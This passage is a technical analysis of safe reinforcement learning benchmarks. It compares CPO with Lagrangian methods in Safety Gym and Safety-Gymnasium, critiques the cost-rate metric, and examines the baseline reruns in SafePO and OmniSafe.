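The version of CPO in the 2019 experiment also lacked the learned failure predictor that had given it a safety margin in most of the 2017 tasks. In the 2017 test without the predictor, CPO still came close to the limit, so the omission wouldn't have mattered much on those tasks. In Safety Gym the robot is near hazards much of the time, so a predictor might add a larger margin there. The experiment also didn't include a run of CPO with a limit stricter than 25, a simpler way to add a margin. The results therefore don't show that CPO would fail with its full safety margin.

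The 2019 results show that CPO did worse than the Lagrangian methods on equal terms. In the 2017 experiments that used a predictor, both CPO and its Lagrangian rival trained with it. Neither side had the predictor in 2019, and the Lagrangian methods still kept costs near the limit without any margin.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. Achiam's thesis adds that the results indicate CPO kept the predicted cost of each new policy within the limit while the real cost exceeded it, so the error was in the prediction rather than in the calculation of the step.

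Such errors can harm CPO more than a Lagrangian method. Suppose every new policy has an episode cost 15 higher than CPO predicted. At a measured cost of 40, CPO plans an update to reach the limit of 25, but the new policy's cost is 40 again. The same error recurs at each update, so the cost never reaches the limit. A Lagrangian method doesn't predict the new policy's cost. It raises the multiplier after every batch while the measured cost stays at 40, until the penalty is large enough to bring the cost down, which also lowers the return. The multiplier lags because it accumulates slowly, but this accumulation also lets it correct a persistent error.

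This explanation fits the data, but the 2019 experiment didn't isolate the cause. The small batches may also have contributed, because an average cost estimated from 30 episodes is noisier than one estimated from the hundreds or thousands of episodes per batch in most of the 2017 tasks. But noise can't fully explain CPO's results, because CPO did worst with Doggo, whose batches held 60 episodes, more than the humanoid's batches in 2017.

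The accounts also differ on how often CPO failed. The thesis chapter on Safety Gym states that CPO failed to enforce the limit in nearly every environment. The next chapter, which comes from a paper Achiam wrote with Stooke and Abbeel, says that Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, and that CPO's approximation errors led to failure "in some cases". The averages by robot fit the first description better. The result led Achiam to move from CPO to improving the Lagrangian multiplier.

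### What a cost rate of 0.025 allows

Before 2019, researchers had no agreed way to score safety during training. Some, including Achiam and colleagues in 2017, compared learning curves by eye and preferred the algorithm with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and insist that the count cover everything the agent does during training, not just separate test episodes.

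Ray, Achiam and Amodei call their choice of the cost rate as a measure of safety during training "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue mainly that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. They also find the rate easier to interpret than a total cost and easy to compare with the cost limit. A run with a cost rate of 0.025 or less counts as having approximately satisfied the constraint throughout training.

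In a run of 10 million steps, that standard allows 250,000 unsafe steps. At 20 steps per crossing, as in the earlier PointGoal1 example, the robot could drive straight through a hazard 12,500 times. A Doggo run could include 2.5 million unsafe steps. If a real robot learned this way, and each unsafe step stood for contact with a person, nobody would call the training safe. The cost rate accurately measures how much harm occurred, but these totals follow from the limit of 25, which the experimenter chooses. A stricter limit would reduce them in proportion.

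The normalised cost rates in the results don't show whether training met even this standard. PPO-Lagrangian's average was 0.245 of PPO's. That ratio would put PPO-Lagrangian at about 0.02, within the limit of 0.025, in an environment where PPO had a cost rate of 0.08, but at 0.049, almost twice the limit, where PPO had a rate of 0.2. The learning curves are a better guide because they show the unscaled cost rate for each environment, with a dashed line at the limit.

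Dividing by the number of steps also favours long runs, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent is unsafe on 10% of its first 2 million steps and on 1% of all later steps. After 10 million steps its cost rate is 0.028, just over the limit. After 100 million steps it is 0.012, well under the limit, even though the total number of unsafe steps has risen from 280,000 to 1.18 million. Doggo's cost rates therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Point or Car, whose runs were a tenth as long.

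The cost rate's other weakness is that swings above and below the limit cancel out. This matters most for the Lagrangian methods. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. In DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, for example, both the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training.

In the 2019 experiment, the Lagrangian methods' average cost rates over training were well under half of CPO's, so their agents behaved more safely overall. The 2017 paper had criticized Lagrangian methods for policies that exceeded the limit during training, and the averages don't show how often this happened. OpenAI released the code for all five algorithms as Safety Starter Agents so that others could check and extend the comparison.

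## What Safety-Gymnasium changed and added

By 2023, Safety Gym had become hard to install. It depends on mujoco-py, which, as Ji and colleagues point out, works only with particular versions of the GCC compiler. Safety Gym needs a version of mujoco-py from October 2019, and mujoco-py was last changed on 19 November 2021. Safety Gym also requires an old version of NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, which can clash with other packages and stop the program with an error. On Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Navigation* documentation page, the developers describe Safety Gym as widely used but unmaintained.

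Safety-Gymnasium connects to MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. Researchers write each task as a short piece of Python code that places the objects and calculates the reward, whereas a Safety Gym task is a list of settings. The simulator calculates the cost from the objects. According to Ji and colleagues, a new environment takes about 100 lines on average.

### Faults in Safety Gym

The most serious fault that Ji and colleagues report is that the natural lidar, the optional sensor that traces rays through the scene, fails to detect objects low on the floor. A robot that relies on it could run into objects it couldn't sense, which would make the algorithm look less safe than it is. The fault doesn't affect scores on the standard benchmark tasks, because those tasks use pseudo-lidar.

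Ji and colleagues also object to rounding each step's cost to 0 or 1, because nudging a vase then has the same cost as hitting it hard. The rounding is a design choice rather than a bug, since researchers can turn it off, but it affects every score. The new suite seems to handle rounding differently. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Circle* lists 500 steps per episode for the new Circle task, yet Ji and colleagues report an average episode cost of 831 for unconstrained PPO with one of the robots at Level 2. Unless they ran longer episodes, some steps must have a cost above 1. A cost limit of 25 would then allow fewer than 25 unsafe steps.

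Another fault is that Safety Gym declares every observation value as unbounded, although lidar readings always lie between 0 and 1. This doesn't affect how the robots behave, but it means a learning program can't use the declared ranges to scale its inputs. In an example on its *Basic Usage* page, Safety-Gymnasium declares the correct range for all 16 lidar readings and leaves only the 12 motion-sensor values unbounded.

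### The new interface and changed robots

After each step, Safety Gym passes four items to the learning program: the next observation, the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and a dictionary of extra information that includes the cost. Safety-Gymnasium returns six items, according to Ji and colleagues. The cost is now a separate item next to the reward, so a programmer is less likely to overlook it.

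The other extra item comes from splitting the end-of-episode flag in two, to match the interface of Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement learning environments. One flag means that the task itself has ended, and the other means that time has run out. Algorithms that predict future reward and cost need this distinction. If an algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, it learns that no reward or cost can follow step 1,000, although the robot could have carried on.

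Most general-purpose learning code is written for the standard five return values, which don't include a separate cost. Safety-Gymnasium therefore includes converters between the two interfaces and a second version of every environment that uses the standard one. That version returns the cost in the info dictionary, and an algorithm that doesn't read it will train as if there were no limit.

Ji and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to reduce excessive oscillation as they moved. A steadier robot may be able to pass closer to a hazard without slipping into it, so the same algorithm could earn a higher return at the same cost. Scores from the two suites are therefore not strictly comparable, even though papers usually refer to both *Safexp-PointGoal1-v0* in Safety Gym and *SafetyPointGoal1-v0* in Safety-Gymnasium as PointGoal1. The change affects five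 of the six environments in SG6, the smaller test set from 2019, because they use Point or Car. Dividing each score by that of PPO in the same suite, as Ray and colleagues did, removes some of the difference but not all of it, because steadier robots may help a policy that avoids hazards more than one that ignores them.

The lidar seems to work as it did in Safety Gym, where readings fall with distance. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page instead gives a reading as the distance divided by the sensor's range, which would rise as the robot moved away. However, an example printout in the documentation fits Safety Gym's formula. The robot in the example starts at most about 1.1 m from the centre of a circle, its sensor has a range of 6 m, and its highest reading is 0.93. That reading means a distance of 0.4 m under Safety Gym's formula, $1-D/6$, where $D$ is the distance in metres, and 5.6 m under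 the formula on the *Objects* page.

### Racecar and Ant

Safety-Gymnasium keeps Point, Car and Doggo and adds two robots for the navigation tasks. One of them, Racecar, follows the design of the MIT Racecar project and drives like a real car. One control sets the speed of its rear wheels, and the other turns its front wheels by up to 45 degrees either way. Car can turn on the spot by spinning its two wheels in opposite directions, but Racecar has to be moving to turn, so it must start steering well before it reaches a hazard. If it stops too close to one, it may have to reverse.

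Ant has four legs with two joints each. It has eight controls, compared with Doggo's 12, and 40 readings from its own motion and joints, compared with Racecar's 12. Like Doggo, it must learn to walk while learning to avoid things. Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on a four-legged ant in 2017, so researchers in the field have used this kind of body for longer than Doggo. Having two walking robots also helps researchers find out whether Doggo's build or walking in general caused the poor results of 2019.

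### Circle and Run

In Run, the robot starts with a random heading and a set speed, and has to reach the other side of the map. It must gain control while already moving, whereas in Goal it starts at rest. Run appears in the 2023 paper but not in the task list of PKU-Alignment's *Safety-Gymnasium Documentation* (2023), so it no longer seems to be supported.

Circle comes from the 2017 experiments with CPO. The robot earns reward for running anticlockwise around a circle, but walls cut off part of the circle, and going beyond them has a cost. The paper by Ji and colleagues defines the reward and cost at each step as

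$$r=\frac{x\,v_y-y\,v_x}{1+|\ell-L|},\qquad c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>x_{\lim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the robot's position relative to the centre, $(v_x,v_y)$ is its velocity, $\ell$ is its distance from the centre, $L$ is the circle's radius, and $x_{\lim}$ is the distance from the centre to each wall. The numerator is the robot's anticlockwise speed multiplied by $\ell$. The denominator is smallest on the circle, so moving inside or outside it reduces the reward. The formula in Safety-Gymnasium's documentation also divides the reward by $\ell$, which leaves only the anticlockwise speed in the numerator.

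Under the documented version, the best safe path follows the circle where it lies between the walls and runs straight along each wall where the circle extends past it. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1.5 m and the walls are 1.1 m to the left and right of its centre, so the circle extends up to 0.4 m past each wall. A robot moving along the circle at unit speed earns 1 per step. If it runs straight along a wall at the same speed, it earns $1/1.4$, or about 0.71, at the wall's midpoint. Near the ends of this stretch it is closer to the circle, but part of its speed carries it towards or away from the centre, so it earns about 0.73. If it kept further from the wall, passing 0.9 m from the centre, it would earn only about 0.63 at the midpoint.

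The best safe lap therefore runs up along one wall, follows the circle across the top, comes down along the other wall and follows the circle across the bottom. When the space between the walls is much narrower than the circle, as it was in 2017, the two straight stretches make up most of the lap. This is why Ji and colleagues describe the best path as two line segments.

Circle tests how precisely an algorithm can keep a robot at the edge of the allowed area. The best path runs along the boundary, so every centimetre of safety margin reduces the reward. In the earlier PointGoal1 example, by contrast, steering around a hazard delayed the robot by only three steps.

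The robot also has no lidar for the walls, only lidar for the circle's centre and its motion sensors, so it has to learn from the cost where the walls are. It can do this because the walls never move and it can work out its own position from its heading and the position of the centre. Level 1 has two walls and Level 2 has four. An episode lasts 500 steps, compared with 1,000 in Goal, so the usual cost limit of 25 allows twice the proportion of unsafe steps, provided that each one costs 1.

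### Speed limits

In the velocity tasks, a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a humanoid, moves through a space without obstacles. It earns reward for moving forwards quickly and receives a cost of 1 on each step when its speed exceeds a threshold. Researchers had used such tasks before, but Ji and colleagues note that no official library existed and each group had to construct the costs itself.

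For a body that moves in a plane, the limit applies to $\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}$, so running diagonally doesn't evade it. For one that moves along a line, it applies to $|v_x|$. Swimmer is an exception. Only its forward speed counts, because it has to wriggle from side to side to move.

The developers set each threshold by experiment. According to the page Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, they trained PPO without a limit for a million steps and took half of the highest speed it reached. The thresholds changed between the first two versions of the tasks:

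| Body | Threshold in v0 | Threshold in v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |

Hopper's speed threshold doubled, Swimmer's rose almost fivefold and Humanoid's fell by 40%, so scores from v0 and v1 can't be compared for most of the bodies. A humanoid that runs at a steady speed of 2, for example, never breaks the limit in v0 but breaks it on every step in v1. The changes also show that the thresholds are arbitrary, since they depend on how well PPO happened to perform rather than on the speed at which a fall or collision would do damage.

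A speed limit is a simpler constraint than a hazard. In the Goal task, hazards are in new places in every episode, and the robot detects them only within 3 m. It has to notice a hazard, work out whether its path crosses it, and turn in time. If it enters the hazard, the cause may be a steering decision many steps earlier. A speed limit is the same everywhere and in every episode. Whether the robot is breaking it depends only on its current speed, and it can return to the limit by slowing down. The algorithm can therefore trace each unit of cost to very recent actions, which makes learning easier.

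The speed tasks are also harder because the cost conflicts directly with the reward. A robot in PointGoal1 can usually go around the hazards with little delay, but a runner is rewarded for speed and must give up much of that speed to obey the limit. When Ji and colleagues trained Ant without a limit, its cost averaged 944 per episode.

This conflict gives researchers a rough estimate of the best possible result, which they don't have for the navigation tasks. A body limited to half its top speed should still be able to earn about half of its maximum reward for moving forwards. Some bodies also earn reward for staying upright, so they can keep more than half of the total. An algorithm that stays within the limit but earns far less than this estimate has clearly failed to learn something.

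### Camera images

Safety-Gymnasium adds tasks in which the robot must rely on a camera. In Safety Gym, the robot can use a separate lidar for each kind of object, so it never has to identify what it detects, and the optional camera shows only simple geometric shapes. Safety-Gymnasium can supply colour images alone or with a depth image, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel.

Three of these tasks repeat Goal, Button and Push on a construction site. In BuildingGoal, the robot must dock at marked positions. At Level 1 it must keep out of hazardous areas, and at Level 2 it must also avoid exhaust fans. In BuildingButton, it operates machines while avoiding other robots. In BuildingPush, it moves a box around restricted areas and, at Level 2, fuel drums.

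The others include two driving tasks. In Race, the robot follows a road to a goal and must avoid the grass and roadside objects. At Level 2, it starts further away. In FormulaOne, the robot starts at one of seven checkpoints on a racetrack and must avoid barriers and fences. Researchers can also run ordinary tasks with camera input by adding "Vision" to the task's name.

Perception becomes harder because the robot has to learn from pixels which objects are dangerous and, without a depth image, how far away they are. Nearer objects can also hide others, which doesn't happen with the lidar. A forward-facing camera misses anything behind the robot, so a policy with some memory of earlier images has an advantage.

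Camera tasks need a new image at every step, which makes training slow. Ji and colleagues report that Safety-Gymnasium renders twice as fast as Safety Gym on an ordinary processor. Safety Gym's rendering method is also much slower on servers without a display, where researchers usually run long experiments.

The 2023 paper has no baseline results for the camera tasks. Its experiments cover 54 environments, of which 40 are navigation tasks with lidar, six are velocity tasks for one controller and eight for several. A researcher who tested a new algorithm on a camera task such as BuildingGoal would therefore have to run the comparison algorithms as well.

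### Several controllers

The multi-agent velocity tasks divide one body among several controllers, each with its own policy. The approach comes from an earlier benchmark, multi-agent MuJoCo, which allows many more divisions. Safety-Gymnasium sets speed thresholds for only eight typical ones, according to its *Safe Multi-Agent* page. These include an ant with one controller for each leg, an ant with two controllers that have two legs each, and a half-cheetah (a flat running body with six joints) with one controller for each joint.

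Ji and colleagues state the problem as a constrained Markov game, which extends the CMDP to $n$ agents. At each step, agent $i$ picks an action $a^i$, and together the actions form the joint action $a=(a^1,\dots,a^n)$. All the agents receive the same reward $R(s,a)$, but each has its own cost functions $C^i_j$ and its own limits $d^i_j$. Leaving out the discounting, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t C^i_j(s_t,a^i_t)\Big]\le d^i_j\;\text{ for every } i \text{ and } j$$

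The agents share a goal, but every safety limit must hold separately, so one agent's safe behavior can't make up for another's unsafe behavior.

The new difficulty is working out which controller caused a violation. When the ant runs too fast, the cost doesn't show whether the front left leg's controller or another leg's was responsible. All the controllers also learn at the same time, so an action that was safe earlier in training may be too strong once the other legs have improved. Separate costs probably add little in these tasks, because the controllers share one body and therefore exceed the speed limit together. They matter more when each agent has its own body.

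The suite has a navigation task of that kind, MultiGoal, although the 2023 paper has no results for it. Two robots share a floor, and each has to reach goals of its own colour. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* page, a robot earns nothing for reaching a goal of the other colour. The task has the same numbers of hazards and vases as Goal, and the same floor size at each level. The robots must also avoid each other, which is harder than avoiding a gremlin because a gremlin always moves in the same circle, while the other robot changes its behaviour as it learns.

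The documentation for this task doesn't make clear whether the robots can sense each other or whether collisions between them have a cost. Its list of lidar readings covers both goals, the hazards and the vases, but not the other robot, and its table of costs has no entry for collisions between robots. Anyone using the task to study collision avoidance should first check both points in the code. The documented reward also differs from the formal definition, because it is calculated for each robot from the distance to its own goal.

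The suite also includes FreightFranka, a wheeled base with an arm that closes a drawer or picks up and places an object. The developers took the idea from automated warehouses. In the multi-agent version, the agents control very different machinery, unlike agents that control the similar legs of an ant.

### Hands with limited joints

The last group of tasks uses a different simulator, Isaac Gym, which runs many copies of a scene in parallel on a graphics processor. This speeds up collecting the large amount of training data the tasks need. Two Shadow Hand robot hands have to pass a ball. It drops near the right hand, which must catch it and throw it to the left hand without touching that hand or rolling the ball across. In the simpler version, the hands stay in place, and the policy receives 398 numbers and controls 40 joints. In the harder version, the hands can also move and turn, so the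 policy receives 422 numbers and has 52 controls, compared with two for Point.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=\exp\big(-0.2\,(\alpha\, d_p+d_r)\big)$$

where $d_p$ is the distance between the ball and its target, $d_r$ is the difference between their orientations, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly in place and falls towards 0 as it moves away.

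The constraints limit the joints of the right forefinger. Safety Joint lets one joint swing only 10 degrees to either side, instead of the usual 20. Safety Finger adds limits on two other joints, which must stay between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees instead of the usual 0 to 90. The cost is 1 at each step where any restricted joint is outside its range. On the Safety-Gymnasium page about multi-agent tasks, the developers say they set such limits because a policy that works well in simulation may push a real hand hard enough to damage it.

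Each restriction halves the range of a joint. If all angles were equally likely, a finger would break the Safety Joint rule half the time and the Safety Finger rule seven times out of eight, because the latter requires all three joints to be in the allowed half at once. An untrained policy therefore probably starts with a very high cost. In PointGoal1, by comparison, hazards cover only about 11% of the floor.

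A joint limit, like a speed limit, never changes, and the hand can sense whether it is exceeding it. The task is difficult because many joints have to work together. The hand must throw without relying on its forefinger's full range of motion. The cost doesn't indicate which joint went out of range, so the algorithm has to infer this by comparing many throws. As with FreightFranka, researchers can train a single policy for both hands or separate policies that have to cooperate.

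### Releases and maintenance

The newest version that Ji and colleagues mention in their README is 1.2.0. When Ecosyste.ms listed the repository in June 2026, the repository had 12 releases, and the developers had last changed the code more than a year earlier. The index's activity figures were about nine months old by then. In the year they cover, users reported nine issues and proposed five changes to the code, and the developers accepted two of the changes. People were still downloading the software, 718 times in one month from the Python Package Index. The listing can't show whether development resumed in the second half of 2026.

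The single install command doesn't install everything described above. Versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0, which updated the camera tasks and the Isaac Gym tasks, were too large for the package index, so users have to download them manually from the project's GitHub page. Researchers who use Safety-Gymnasium should state the version, since their sets of tasks may differ.

Safety-Gymnasium is also starting to have a milder form of the dependency problem that made Safety Gym hard to use. It requires exact versions of several packages, including MuJoCo 2.3.0 and Gymnasium 0.26.3, and doesn't support Python 3.11 because of a conflict with one of them. Users can still install it with an older version of Python, and since MuJoCo is still in development, an update would take far less work than the 2023 rebuild.

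## The baselines rerun in other code

The 2019 scores came from one code base, Safety Starter Agents. Ji and colleagues did the largest rerun in other code, using SafePO (Safe Policy Optimization), their own library of 16 algorithms. It includes PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, along with newer algorithms and four for bodies with several controllers.

### What changed from 2019

The cost limit was again 25, but much else was different.

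| | 2019 | SafePO |
|---|---|---|
| Point and Car | Original physics | Adjusted to oscillate less |
| Hidden layers for Point and Car | 256 and 256 units | 64 and 64 units |
| Steps per batch | 30,000, or 60,000 for Doggo | 20,000 |
| What the scores measure | Return and cost at the end of training, and the cost rate | Return and cost in separate tests after training |

The smaller batches give each update a noisier estimate of the cost. With 20 episodes instead of 30, the typical error is about a fifth larger.

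SafePO's main tables have no cost rate, so they don't show how safe the agents were during training. A bar chart in the paper gives some idea by sorting costs during training into bands from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more time than CPO in both extreme bands.

The tables also have no error bars, and some entries probably come from very few runs. Ji and colleagues tested policies over ten "evaluation iterations" and several random seeds. In the rows for the Ant robot, 71 of the 72 average costs are multiples of 0.05. Averages over 20 episodes would produce this pattern, so those rows may come from two runs with ten test episodes each.

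### A different order on PointGoal1

In 2019, the Lagrangian methods kept costs close to the limit, while CPO exceeded it. SafePO's results on PointGoal1 look quite different. The last two columns show the same costs on SafePO's scale and on the 2019 scale.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Cost divided by limit | 2019 violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 1.50 | 0.54 |
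| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 1.10 | 0.11 |

CPO exceeded the limit by no more than 10% and kept 78% of PPO's return. PPO-Lagrangian had a much lower return and still exceeded the limit by half. But TRPO-Lagrangian was the only one of the three to meet the limit, so it would rank first under the 2019 rule. The reversal on this task therefore applies to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, not to Lagrangian methods in general.

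### Why the scale matters

PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 37.62 is 1.50 times the limit. The 2019 violation score compares its excess with PPO's excess:

$$\frac{37.62-25}{48.20-25}=0.54$$

PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 22% lower than PPO's, which is a third way to describe the same result. All three figures are correct, but they give different impressions of how badly PPO-Lagrangian did.

The choice of scale can also reverse a comparison between tasks. On CarButton1, CPO's cost was 43.73, or 1.75 times the limit, which is worse than PPO-Lagrangian's 1.50 on PointGoal1. But unconstrained PPO had a cost of 399 on CarButton1, so CPO's violation score on the 2019 scale is only 0.05, less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's 0.54. SafePO's scale is better for judging whether a policy is acceptable, because the limit doesn't depend on PPO's cost, while the 2019 scale is better for judging how much of the unsafe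 behaviour an algorithm removed.

Averaging over several tasks can also hide violations. SafePO's scale continues below 1, the cost limit, as a policy gets safer, so a very low cost on one task can offset a violation on another. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.84 times the limit over the 20 Level 1 navigation tasks but exceeded the limit on six of them.

Both experiments divide returns by PPO's, which inflates scores when PPO's return is low. On PointPush1, PPO's return was only 0.82, so CPO's return of 1.82, though small in absolute terms, gave it a score of 2.22.

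### The tasks that both experiments share

Besides PointGoal1, both experiments cover the other eight Level 1 tasks that combine Goal, Button or Push with Point, Car or Doggo. The next table shows SafePO's results on all nine, converted with the 2019 formulas, beside the 2019 averages for Level 1. Each cell gives the normalised return and then the violation.

| Algorithm | 2019 | SafePO |
|---|---|---|
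| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.10 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.08 |

The Lagrangian methods did about as well as before. TRPO-Lagrangian's scores hardly changed, and PPO-Lagrangian's violation rose only because of the three Point tasks. CPO changed much more. Its normalised return fell by about a third, and its violation fell almost to zero.

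The comparison slightly favors SafePO because its published costs are averages over runs, so a run below the limit can offset one above it. In the 2019 score, runs couldn't offset each other this way. This difference is probably too small to explain a fall from 0.76 to 0.08. CPO's average return also depends heavily on its score of 2.22 on PointPush1. Without that task, the average falls to 0.42, below TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.48.

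CPO looks less safe on the full set of 20 navigation tasks at Level 1, which adds the Circle task and the Ant and Racecar robots. PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 14 of them, and TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on eight each. According to SafePO's documentation, CPO is steadier but violates the constraint more often, while PPO-Lagrangian fluctuates widely but has a lower cost overall. These findings are much closer to the 2019 conclusion than the PointGoal1 scores are.

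### One algorithm in three code bases

CPO's improvement could come from the new physics of Point and Car or from the new code. Ji and colleagues also tested other people's implementations to check their own. The table gives CPO's results in SafePO, OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms, another open-source library. Each cell lists the return relative to PPO's, then the cost relative to the limit.

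| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| PointButton1 | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| CarButton1 | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.34 / 3.65 | −0.06 / 3.30 |

On PointGoal1, CPO earned nearly the same return in SafePO and in OpenAI's code, but its cost was 10% over the limit in one and 99% over in the other. In RL-Safety-Algorithms, its cost was about the same as in OpenAI's code, but its return was little more than a third as high.

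The 2019 order reappears in OpenAI's code. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.66 and 0.77 on PointGoal1, and TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.65 and 0.94, so both met the limit, while CPO had twice the permitted cost. The full comparison also covers speed-limit tasks, which Safety Gym doesn't have, so all three libraries presumably ran in Safety-Gymnasium. If so, the new physics can't explain why CPO did better in SafePO, and the difference must come from the code or its settings, such as network size, which the experiment doesn't separate.

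CPO's cost was over the limit in all 12 cells of the table. Ray and colleagues' finding that CPO overshoots therefore holds on these tasks, but the size of the overshoot depends on the implementation. On the two Button tasks, CPO overshot by less in SafePO than in OpenAI's code, but it lost most of its return. On PointButton1, for example, it kept 12% of PPO's return in SafePO, compared with 70% in OpenAI's code.

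Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO does as well as the other libraries or better. They compare implementations by dividing each one's mean return over ten tasks by its mean cost. PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 in SafePO and 0.41 in OpenAI's code. However, this ratio rewards lower cost even after the policy has met the limit, while a CMDP only requires cost to stay within the limit. SafePO's advantage comes from the speed-limit tasks. With Humanoid, its version earned 72% of PPO's return and OpenAI's earned 7%. But on PointGoal1, OpenAI's version earned more than SafePO's at about half the cost.

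The differences matter for later research because other groups have adopted SafePO. Wagner and colleagues, for example, added their own algorithm to the library and compared it with the existing versions of PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

### Speed limits

Ji and colleagues report that in the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98% lower than PPO's, while its reward was only 45% lower. Both figures match their tables. The average cost over the six bodies was 742 for PPO and 13 for PPO-Lagrangian.

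The 98% reduction in cost is less impressive than it sounds, because PPO was breaking the speed limit on most steps. A policy with a cost of exactly 25 would have a cost 97% lower than PPO's. The 45% is also about what one would expect from good algorithms when the speed limit is half of PPO's top speed. All the constrained algorithms kept roughly half of PPO's return, so these tasks barely distinguish between them.

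The paper also claims that all the constrained algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the velocity tasks. Four of the 48 results in its own tables are over:

| Algorithm | Body | Cost | Cost divided by limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Humanoid | 59.85 | 2.39 |
| FOCOPS | Swimmer | 32.62 | 1.30 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Swimmer | 27.68 | 1.11 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | HalfCheetah | 25.23 | 1.01 |

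FOCOPS is one of the newer algorithms. The paper's normalised table lists Humanoid's value as 2.38. The claim is true only of averages over all six bodies. TRPO-Lagrangian's average is 24.4, just inside the limit, because low costs with the other bodies offset Humanoid's high cost.

A second table from the same group suggests what went wrong with Humanoid. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of results for the group's other library, gives TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on this task as 59.56, with a standard deviation of 117.37. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that large means a few results were very bad and most were low. For example, four runs with a cost of 1 and a fifth with a cost of 294 would give almost exactly these figures. The problem may therefore be an occasional failed run rather than a policy that is always too fast. The difference matters to anyone who has to deploy the result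 of one training run, but it can't be seen from a single average.

### Several controllers

SafePO includes two constrained algorithms for bodies with several controllers. MAPPO-Lagrangian extends PPO-Lagrangian, and MACPO extends CPO. Ji and colleagues tested both on the eight multi-agent velocity tasks.

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven tasks, and on six of those its cost was below 1. It exceeded the limit on the two-controller Swimmer, with a cost of 59.73. The appendix includes this result, but the summary table in the main text lists only seven tasks and omits it. MACPO exceeded the limit on four tasks, by at most 30%.

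A robot can keep its cost near zero here without being too cautious. If it always runs just below the speed limit, it has no cost and loses very little reward compared with one that breaks the speed limit on 25 steps. But MAPPO-Lagrangian does seem to have been too cautious with the half-cheetah. When six controllers each moved one joint, its return was 1,439, while MACPO's was 1,831 and MACPO also met the cost limit.

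The settings may be partly responsible. The multiplier's step size was 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 0.035 for the single-controller methods, and MAPPO-Lagrangian used plain gradient steps instead of Adam. Plain gradient steps grow with the size of the violation, so they could have pushed the multiplier very high early in training, when the robot is running far too fast. The single-controller results therefore differ in these settings as well as in the number of controllers.

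### Walking robots

On DoggoGoal2, PPO earned a return of 42.04 at a cost of 123.30. The eight constrained algorithms earned returns between 0.02 and 0.28. Seven of them had a cost of zero, and the other had a cost of 3.33. All eight met the cost limit, but none reached goals at a useful rate, and a chart of violations alone would not show that failure.

The Lagrangian methods had also failed with Doggo in 2019, but CPO had learned to move it, though it exceeded the limit. SafePO's CPO kept closer to the limit than OpenAI's version, but its return on DoggoGoal2 was only 0.03.

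SafePO's results on the Circle task show that a cost limit doesn't always stop Doggo from learning to walk. On DoggoCircle1, PPO-Lagrangian earned 32.03, or 77% of PPO's return, with a cost of 11.50. Circle has no scattered objects to avoid, so the main difficulty on DoggoGoal2 is probably steering precisely while walking. The car-like robots also did badly at Level 2, though they don't have to learn to walk. On CarGoal2, the best return within the limit was 3.28, about a tenth of PPO's.

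According to SafePO's *Efficient Commands*, the library's automatic benchmark tools leave out the Doggo robot, so checking the Doggo results takes extra work.

### Reruns by the same group and by others

OmniSafe's table is a useful check on the PointGoal1 result because it includes standard deviations. After ten million training steps, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 12.96 and a cost of 25.80 ± 34.99. CPO had a return of 20.46 and a cost of 28.84 ± 7.76. The returns are close to SafePO's, but in OmniSafe's table PPO-Lagrangian's cost is almost at the limit and lower than CPO's. PPO-Lagrangian's cost varies so widely that chance alone could explain much of the difference between 25.80 and SafePO's 37.62.

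OmniSafe isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same group as Safety-Gymnasium. Their tables both list PPO's cost on PointGoal2 as 159.28, so they may share some runs.

Researchers using other code have mostly found the same pattern as in 2019. *GUARD* (2023), a separate benchmark with its own robots and tasks, reports that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall and CPO-type methods came second. CPO-type methods tended to keep returns close to those of unconstrained learning but were less safe as a result, especially with more complex robots. Lagrangian methods struggled to earn reward with robot arms.

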